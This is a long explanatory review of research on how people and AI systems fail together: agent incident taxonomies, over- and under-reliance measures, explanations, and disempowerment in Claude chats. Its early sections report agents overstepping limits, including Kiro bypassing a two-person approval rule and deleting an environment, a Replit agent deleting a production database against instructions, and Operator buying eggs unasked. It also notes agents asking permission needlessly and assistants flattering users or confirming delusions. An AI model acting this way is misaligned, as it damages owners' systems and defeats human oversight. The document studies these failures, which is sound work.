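The harm from overextended authority also changes as autonomy increases, from disclosing information to taking damaging actions. At low autonomy, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private. At high autonomy, Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The affected service was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

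Amazon disputes the *Financial Times* report that made this outage widely known. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the outage affected only one cost-tracking service in one region. GeekWire pointed out that the dispute is about who or what is responsible when an agent is involved. The outage could still fit the category under Amazon's explanation, since a misconfigured role can give an agent more authority than anyone intended. However, Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, so there may have been no firm two-person rule to bypass.

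The clearest numerical difference is in "no timely intervention", where 54 of the 60 incidents involve high autonomy. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A person watching the screen could not have stopped it, but an approval step before the deletion might have saved the data.

Approval steps can also fail. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip the step, that the step can be missing for the one operation where it matters, and that people can end up approving everything, as Mitchell and colleagues also warn. Written instructions are weaker than approval steps. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database after a company founder had told it to make no changes. Limiting what the agent can do is safer. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.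 Without the ability to pay, it could have searched for eggs but not bought them.

The comparison between levels has several limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so part of the difference may be between older and newer products. The team also developed the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases needed no new mode. Some of the low-autonomy coding is also odd. For example, it includes a notification in which Apple's software announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played, although it is hard to see how the phone's owner took part.

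The taxonomy excludes failures that occur entirely between agents unless the consequences reach people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers these failures with 20 further failure modes. In one, an agent keeps sending requests to agents that have already replied that they are unavailable. Limits on permission can also be lost as agents pass work along. This resembles the overextended authority in Wang and colleagues' scheme, except that no person is present at the point where it happens.

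### Failures that users report themselves

Incident databases miss the failures that annoy users but don't make the news. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for these in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. They counted it as a failure when an agent departed from how the user expected it to carry out a task, even if it finished the task. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category, with 15.4 per cent of the failures, is agents that keep running without making progress. Wang and colleagues have no mode for this, probably because wasting a user's time rarely becomes a public incident.

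In another category, the agent asks for permission when it should have continued. These cases make up only 1.2 per cent of the reports, but they show that involving people more often also has drawbacks.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about the same categories, and each person rated five. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This is a problem for human oversight, although the ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not tests of what people notice. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, yet nobody had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure. Counts of public complaints seem to show what people find worth complaining about rather than how common each failure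 is, and the same caution applies to counts based on press reports.

The kinds of failure described in the posts may also change as people delegate more. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reports about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about wasted resources and agents that stopped too early or too late rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks. That is plausible, but because the shares add up to 100 per cent, a fall in the number of one kind of complaint would raise the shares of the others even if their numbers stayed the same.

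### Comparing the three schemes

| | Ahmed and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | A risk to collaboration | A risk scenario in a job task | A breakdown between people and an agent |
| Evidence | Published research on several professions | 8,356 generated scenarios and 233 documented cases | 695 public incidents |
| Poorly judged reliance | "Trust miscalibration", in both directions | Largely inside "capability erosion" | Over-reliance under several modes; no place for under-reliance |
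| Lost skill | "Capability erosion" | "Capability erosion", mixed with failure to check | Part of "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency" |
| Nobody to answer for a decision | "Accountability gap" | No category by name | "No effective repair", if the person can't obtain a remedy |
| Captures best | Strain on workers, and possible links between risks | Risks of a specific task before anyone is harmed | What people could see, stop or undo |
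| Misses | Whether the links are real, and how strong they are | How often the risks occur; harm to people outside the workplace | Failures that nobody reported; good output that people rejected |

All three teams agree that putting a person in the loop doesn't make a system safe, and that better models won't remove every failure. But the studies aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. La Malfa and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that reliable automation leaves people badly prepared to take over when it fails. Ahmed and colleagues draw on later research in the same tradition. The model that wrote La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios had very likely learned from text that repeats Bainbridge's argument. Wang and colleagues' incidents are the strongest support because they are real, though they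 can't show how often human involvement succeeded.

The schemes differ on who is harmed when an agent works alone. In La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, it is mainly the organisation. Wang and colleagues found high-autonomy incidents that hurt people with no connection to the agent, such as a gym member who lost a place on a waiting list because somebody else's agent was experimenting with the booking system. The terms don't match exactly either. An agent that runs by itself after a worker approves its plan counts as high autonomy for Wang and colleagues, but it could count as augmentation for La Malfa and colleagues because the worker still takes part in the task. If the benefits office removed its officers altogether, La Malfa and colleagues' categories would direct attention mostly to the office's finances, operations and reputation, although tenants could lose their homes.

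## Relying on AI too much or too little

If the benefits office keeps its officers, the results depend on which recommendations they accept. An officer who accepts too many lets the system's mistakes through, while one who accepts too few adds new mistakes. Both are miscalibrated reliance, because the officer's reliance doesn't match how good the system is on the particular claim.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

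Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option. An officer with sixty claims to close may likewise accept recommendations from a system they think is poor. Asking people how much they rely on a system is therefore a weak substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

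*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Over-reliance means accepting output that one should have rejected or checked, and automation bias is only one possible cause. An officer who never opens the payslips because of the quota is over-relying on the system, but has seen no contradictory evidence to disregard. A colleague who opens them, notices the back pay and still assumes the system must be right shows automation bias. A lower quota would help the first officer but probably not the second.

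Human factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The officer who stops the cleaner's support makes an error of commission. If the system failed to flag an underpaid claimant and the officer never looked, that would be an error of omission. Most of the experiments below show people a recommendation for every case, so they measure errors of commission.

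The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures don't estimate how often radiologists are misled at work, because the researchers invented the suggestions, and a run of correct advice followed by a 30 per cent error rate is unusually likely to mislead.

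### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Many studies call reliance appropriate if a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and points out that nobody can judge reliance this way until the result is known. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. If one repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although the lender had no way to tell them apart.

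Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, relying on the AI is appropriate if the person could expect it to do better than they would. In their example, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time is unsure of an answer and accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, but the advice turns out to be wrong. This person over-relied by the outcome standard but acted sensibly by the strategy standard. The strategy standard seems correct here, since habitually rejecting such advice would make them wrong far more often.

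The strategy standard still needs a rule about what information the person should have used. An officer who knows only that the system is right in 90 per cent of claims, and that officers alone are right in 80 per cent, could defend accepting its recommendation on the cleaner's claim without checking it. The payslips would have changed the officer's expectation that the system would do better. Fok and Weld list several possible bases for such an expectation, including past performance and the details of the case, but don't say which of these a person must consult.

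A fair way to judge the officer is by what they could have learned with reasonable effort. If the quota left no time to open the file, the officer may have been sensible to rely on the system, and the manager's quota made a bad outcome likely. To estimate harm, an investigator still has to count outcomes, because the claimant loses her money even if the officer acted sensibly.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

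Schemmer and colleagues measure outcomes in a way that shows whether advice changed anybody's mind. A person answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The method ignores cases where the advice matches the first answer, since the person could be relying on either. The remaining cases give two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person starts wrong, the AI is right and the person switches, divided by all cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right.
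- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person holds firm, divided by all cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose that in 50 claims an officer's first decision is wrong and the AI is right, and the officer switches to the AI's answer in 35. RAIR is 35/50 = 0.70, and the other 15 claims are cases of under-reliance. In another 20 claims, the officer's first decision is right and the AI is wrong, and the officer keeps that decision in 8. RSR is 8/20 = 0.40, and the other 12 claims are cases of over-reliance.

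The officer is right in 43 of these 70 disagreements, compared with 20 if the officer had always ignored the system and 50 if the officer had always followed it. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so this officer's result does not qualify.

Leaving out cases where the officer and the system agree can miss some overreliance. If both make the same mistake, the system's agreement may stop the officer from looking again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The method also requires officers to give an answer before they see the advice, which few offices ask for and which may change how people treat the advice.

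### Relying at the wrong rate and on the wrong cases

An RSR of 0.40 suggests that the officer trusts the system too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be misleading. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The officer went with the AI in 47 of 70 disagreements (35 + 12), or 67 per cent. The paper then compares a person's reliance level with what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information.

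Suppose 50 of the disagreements concern ordinary wages, where the AI is right in 45, and 20 concern back pay, where it is right in only 5. An ideal decision-maker who can see each claim's type but can't know the right answer would follow the AI on wages and the officer's first answer on back pay.

| Strategy | Name in the framework | Right answers out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the better adviser, here the AI | Rational baseline | 50 |
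| Follow the AI on wages only | Rational benchmark | 60 |
| Accept 47 recommendations, as the officer did, but choose the best 47 | Mis-reliant rational benchmark | 57.6 |
| What the officer did | Behavioural performance | 43 |

The third figure comes from accepting 47 of the 50 wage recommendations, which gives 47 × 0.9 = 42.3 right answers. The officer's own answers add 0.3 on the other three wage claims and 15 on back pay.

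The officer's total loss against the benchmark is 17 answers. Of these, 2.4 are **reliance loss**, which comes from accepting the wrong number of recommendations, and 14.6 are **discrimination loss**, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues divide both by the 10-answer gap between baseline and benchmark, giving 0.24 and 1.46. The ideal reliance level is 50/70, or 71 per cent, so this officer accepted slightly too few recommendations, although the RSR suggests the opposite. Telling the officer to trust the system less would increase the loss, but marking the claims with back pay could reduce it a great deal.

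Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance. The participants did accept more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

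The framework depends on estimating what an ideal decision-maker could learn from the available information. This is simple with two types of claim but difficult when each case is a different text, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound.

### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

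The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
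| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The idea fits Guo and colleagues' emphasis on telling cases apart, although the meta-analysis didn't test it directly. Most of the experiments predate current language models, and researchers chose the tasks, so the averages may not hold for ordinary work.

Later medical experiments also find losses from relying on AI too much and too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The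 physicians may have rejected good advice or not asked the model the right questions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians rely too much on AI. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model and that those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. The course therefore didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped because it had no untrained group.

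*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for comparing the two failures. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries made 736 decisions. Each physician answered a question, saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. RAIR was 64.3 per cent and RSR 64.6 per cent, but both varied greatly with how the physicians judged the citations.

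| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice that seemed well supported. The groups are small, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned to see good or bad citations, so those already convinced by the answer may have judged its citations more favourably.

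In the same counts, relying too little on the model was the larger problem. Physicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always following it.

### When explanations help

An explanation can increase over-reliance because people take it as a sign that the system is competent. A true and sensible-sounding reason from the benefits system, such as "the claimant's income rose sharply last month", makes a wrong recommendation easier to accept. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

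Their clearest example is a maze in which an AI highlights a proposed route. A person can check in seconds whether the route crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. Highlighting the words that influenced a prediction about a film review doesn't help in the same way, because those words may be positive even though the review as a whole is negative. For the benefits officer, a useful explanation would put the payslip line "arrears, four months" beside the system's estimate of the monthly wage.

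Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the other 24, people working with AI either didn't outperform both or did just as well without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were available, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

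*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people over-rely on AI when checking takes too much effort. People may therefore not read an explanation even when it is complete and accurate. The paper compares a highlighted path through a maze with a written description of the solution, and predicts that people will over-rely less with the highlighted path because it is easier to follow.

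*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes that verification is essential. An explanation can also help by suggesting that the AI is likely to be wrong, without revealing the right answer. Fok and Weld themselves mention a lung scan on which the AI highlights a mark outside the lung. The doctor still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer but has good reason to doubt the AI.

In experiments, explanations often make people accept more AI advice overall. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting influential words raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while RSR changed little, from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, so the explanations mainly reduced under-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to higher RAIR than highlighting features, but lower RSR than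 no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people accept more advice, with no measurable difference between correct and incorrect advice. Their overall results improved by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but if most of the advice is right, accepting more of it can improve results without any better judgement.

The format of the AI's output also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Output with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

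Spitzer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases if they saw a ranked list of diagnoses, compared with about 30 per cent if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent if they saw a bare diagnosis. The list seems to have made the first diagnosis more credible, although seeing alternatives should encourage people to consider other possibilities. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the model being more accurate in that format, at 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent for the bare diagnosis. In cases where the model did equally well in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

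Chanda and colleagues' result adds a difficulty for Fok and Weld's theory, since citations seem to offer the kind of check that Fok and Weld recommend. But a physician can confirm that a source supports an answer without confirming that the answer is right. For example, a textbook passage can accurately describe the disease the AI named when the patient has a different one.

### Making people decide first

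Another remedy is to hide the AI's advice until the person has recorded an answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency known as anchoring. Requiring an answer first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which reviews earlier work, reports that cognitive forcing designs reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This is plausible because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. If an AI is usually right, the added under-reliance could cause more errors than the reduction in over-reliance prevents.

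Direct comparisons don't show a clear advantage in having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy, though Guo and colleagues question that conclusion because the best achievable performance differed between the groups. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion for physicians. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians decided first but still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation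 seemed to support the wrong one.

The extra effort is easier to establish. If an unaided assessment takes four minutes, doing one for each of sixty claims a day takes four hours, and the system saves hardly any work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

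The office could ask for a prior decision only on claims where the system is known to be weak, such as those with back pay. This works if the system's errors follow a pattern people can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if errors are random, nobody can pick out the bad advice, and the best policy is to follow whichever adviser is better on average.

### Over-reliance on language models

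The measures so far assume one piece of advice and one right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these assumptions fail for language models for three reasons. People use them over many turns, so no single moment separates the person's view from the AI's. An answer can be partly right, and a user may accept one sentence and reject the next. People also ask for advice on careers and relationships, where there may be no correct answer.

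Proposed measures of reliance include how much of the model's text survives in a user's final draft, whether early suggestions shape later choices, and whether users open the sources. Researchers could also plant errors in controlled studies and record who catches them. Suggested remedies include having models express uncertainty better and having interfaces require an extra click before an important step.

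For tasks without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would define over-reliance as using the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition again makes over-reliance depend partly on luck. A jobseeker who follows sound advice but loses the job to a stronger candidate would count as having over-relied.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to an AI become less willing to leave a question unanswered, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This effect is hard to capture with RAIR and RSR. RSR doesn't count someone who would have admitted ignorance but instead repeats a fabricated answer, because that person never had a correct answer to abandon.

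Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of widespread harm is limited, and attribute this partly to poor measurement. They used three language models to search 1,339 records in the AI Incident Database for over-reliance, and found that it had accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. But like other incident counts, theirs misses most cases of under-reliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared information for physicians before consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with this help from notes written without it, which suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The test would probably miss it if physicians occasionally deferred to the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong.

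### Whether better models reverse the problem

A more accurate model gives people fewer mistakes to accept and more correct answers to reject. If the model in the earlier example of 1,000 cases were 99 per cent accurate, officers who accepted everything would let through 10 mistakes, while officers who overrode just 2 per cent of the correct recommendations would add about 20. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study already lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people reduced performance when the AI was better than people working alone.

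Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors become harder to detect because the output is more convincing, and that people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons. Both points are reasonable, but officers still can't let through more than the 10 mistakes that exist. To be the larger problem, over-reliance would have to do more damage per case, as a lost home does compared with a delayed payment. Many offices that use the same model could also all make the same mistake, and long reliance may weaken the skills officers need to catch the remaining errors.

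High average accuracy can also hide a group of cases that the system handles unreliably. In an office with 10,000 claims a year, a system that misreads half of the 50 claims involving back pay and gets everything else right is 99.75 per cent accurate. Telling officers to trust it would prevent needless overrides but leave 25 claimants with the wrong decision. Telling them to doubt every recommendation would help some of the 25 and probably harm other claimants. If the office knows about the weakness, officers can accept the other 9,950 recommendations and check the payslips for these 50, about one a week.

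## Loss of autonomy and of skill

An officer who accepts an AI system's recommendations on 9,950 of 10,000 claims a year and checks only the other 50 gets very little practice at assessing claims. Many taxonomies would put any resulting loss of skill under autonomy. The same heading often covers a claimant who can't appeal and a chatbot user who adopts the chatbot's opinions, although all three people have lost different things and need different help.

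### Three losses under one heading

Autonomy loss, in the broad sense, means that a person becomes less able to form their own judgements and act on them. There are at least three kinds.

| What the person loses | Definition | Example | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Somebody else decides about the person, who has no effective way to challenge the decision | The cleaner loses her housing support and finds nobody to appeal to | An appeal that can change the result |
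| Independent judgement | A system influences the person's beliefs, values or choices so that they no longer fit the facts or what the person cares about | A man describes a quarrel to a chatbot, accepts its verdict that his partner is "toxic", and leaves her | Accurate information and a chance to reach his own view |
| Skill | The person can no longer do without the system what they could do before | A radiologist can no longer spot what the software misses | Practice without the software |

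Each loss can occur alone. The cleaner has her own view of the decision and could argue her case well, but nobody listens. The man can still weigh up a quarrel for himself, but he didn't this time. The radiologist is allowed to overrule the software but no longer knows when she should.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites Carina Prunkl's simpler division of autonomy into authenticity, which means pursuing goals that are truly one's own, and agency, which means being able to pursue goals and influence the world. Agency in this sense covers both contestability and skill, since people can fail to influence the world because nobody will listen or because they no longer know how. A harm taxonomy has reason to separate these two cases, because an appeals process helps only with the first and retraining only with the second.

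Established categories often don't separate losing the ability to contest a decision, handing decisions over to AI, and losing skills. Shelby and colleagues' "loss of agency or control" is broad enough to cover all three, and MIT's subdomain 5.2 combines delegated decisions with declining mental ability. Wang and colleagues have one failure mode for people who depend on an agent's judgement and people who depend on it for tasks they once managed. La Malfa and colleagues mention workers who can't contest a decision because responsibility is too widely spread, but they don't give this its own category. An employer couldn't tell from a high count under "loss of agency or control" whether to set up an appeals process or a training course.

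### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Most of the evidence on independent judgement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

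They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their view of reality. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest when they otherwise wouldn't. Or the person might be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment, which then misstates their position. In the last case the person's knowledge and values are intact, and only the action is wrong.

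A person's values are rarely clear from a chat transcript, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on three scales, each of which includes a level for no potential.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
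|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI flatters the user or lets a small factual error stand | It supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
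| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They expect rates to differ considerably between companies' assistants, so this figure is only an illustration.

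The rate depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent each of those about society and culture and those about healthcare and wellness. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for somebody who uses the assistant to decide whether to end a marriage.

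Reality distortion most often occurred when the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already believed. Users said that their neighbours were watching them or that they had a divine mission, the assistant emphatically agreed, and they built further claims on that agreement. The assistant rarely invented false claims outright. Users seeking value judgements typically asked who was right in a dispute and accepted the assistant's verdict on someone it had never heard from. When it came to actions, users asked the assistant to write complete messages to partners or employers and seemed to send them unchanged.

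The study also recorded four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and personal vulnerability. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each condition, but the correlation can't show which came first. Somebody in a crisis may seek more direction from an assistant, and bad direction may deepen the crisis.

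### The trend and the ratings

To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the subjects with the highest rates, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

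The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed over several months. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. Or better models may have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The data can't separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. Companies use human preferences to train their models, so an assistant could learn to please people in ways that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

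The ratings are hard to interpret because users rate a whole conversation and never see the alternative in which the assistant declined to judge the partner or write the message. A user who gives a thumbs up to a well-written message may simply like the writing.

### Potential and observed harm

Disempowerment potential is closer to a hazard than to a harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, someone who lets an assistant write every email to their landlord could be rated high for action distortion potential even if each email says what they wanted to say.

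The study looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or action taken on a false belief. It found actual reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and actual action distortion in about 270 (0.018 per cent). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the assistant had confirmed. Others had sent messages the assistant wrote, then told it "it wasn't me". The study found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample.

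Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so. That is reasonable, but false alarms could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one conversation in 5,000, it would produce 300 false cases, more than the total for action distortion. At least one of the study's other measures had a serious problem with false alarms. Among conversations flagged because the user treated the AI as an authority, the second most common type had the roles reversed, with users requiring the AI to call them "Master".

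More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The study therefore supports any exact rate less well than it supports the broad pattern of much more potential in personal subjects than in technical ones.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Skill is easier to measure than authenticity, because researchers can take the system away and see what people do. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in 2025, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres then performed some colonoscopies with the software and some without it, depending on the date.

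The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer), fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop was real and AI caused it, doctors would find no adenoma in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

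The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, and doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, and it is unclear whether the missed growths were the dangerous ones.

Several things other than lost skill could explain the drop:

- **Workload.** Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, counting those with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
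- **Time spent looking.** Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. This figure would have helped to test Osmani's explanation.
- **Changes at work.** Another expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre mentions major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study.
- **Different patients.** The later group contained more men and more people under sedation, and it isn't clear that every later patient was randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

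The difference in sex between the groups can't explain the lower detection rate after exposure to AI. Men were more likely than women to have an adenoma found, and the group examined after exposure had a larger share of men, so its detection rate should have been higher. The study adjusted for the differences it had measured and still found lower odds of detection after exposure, but it couldn't adjust for workload or inspection time, which it hadn't recorded.

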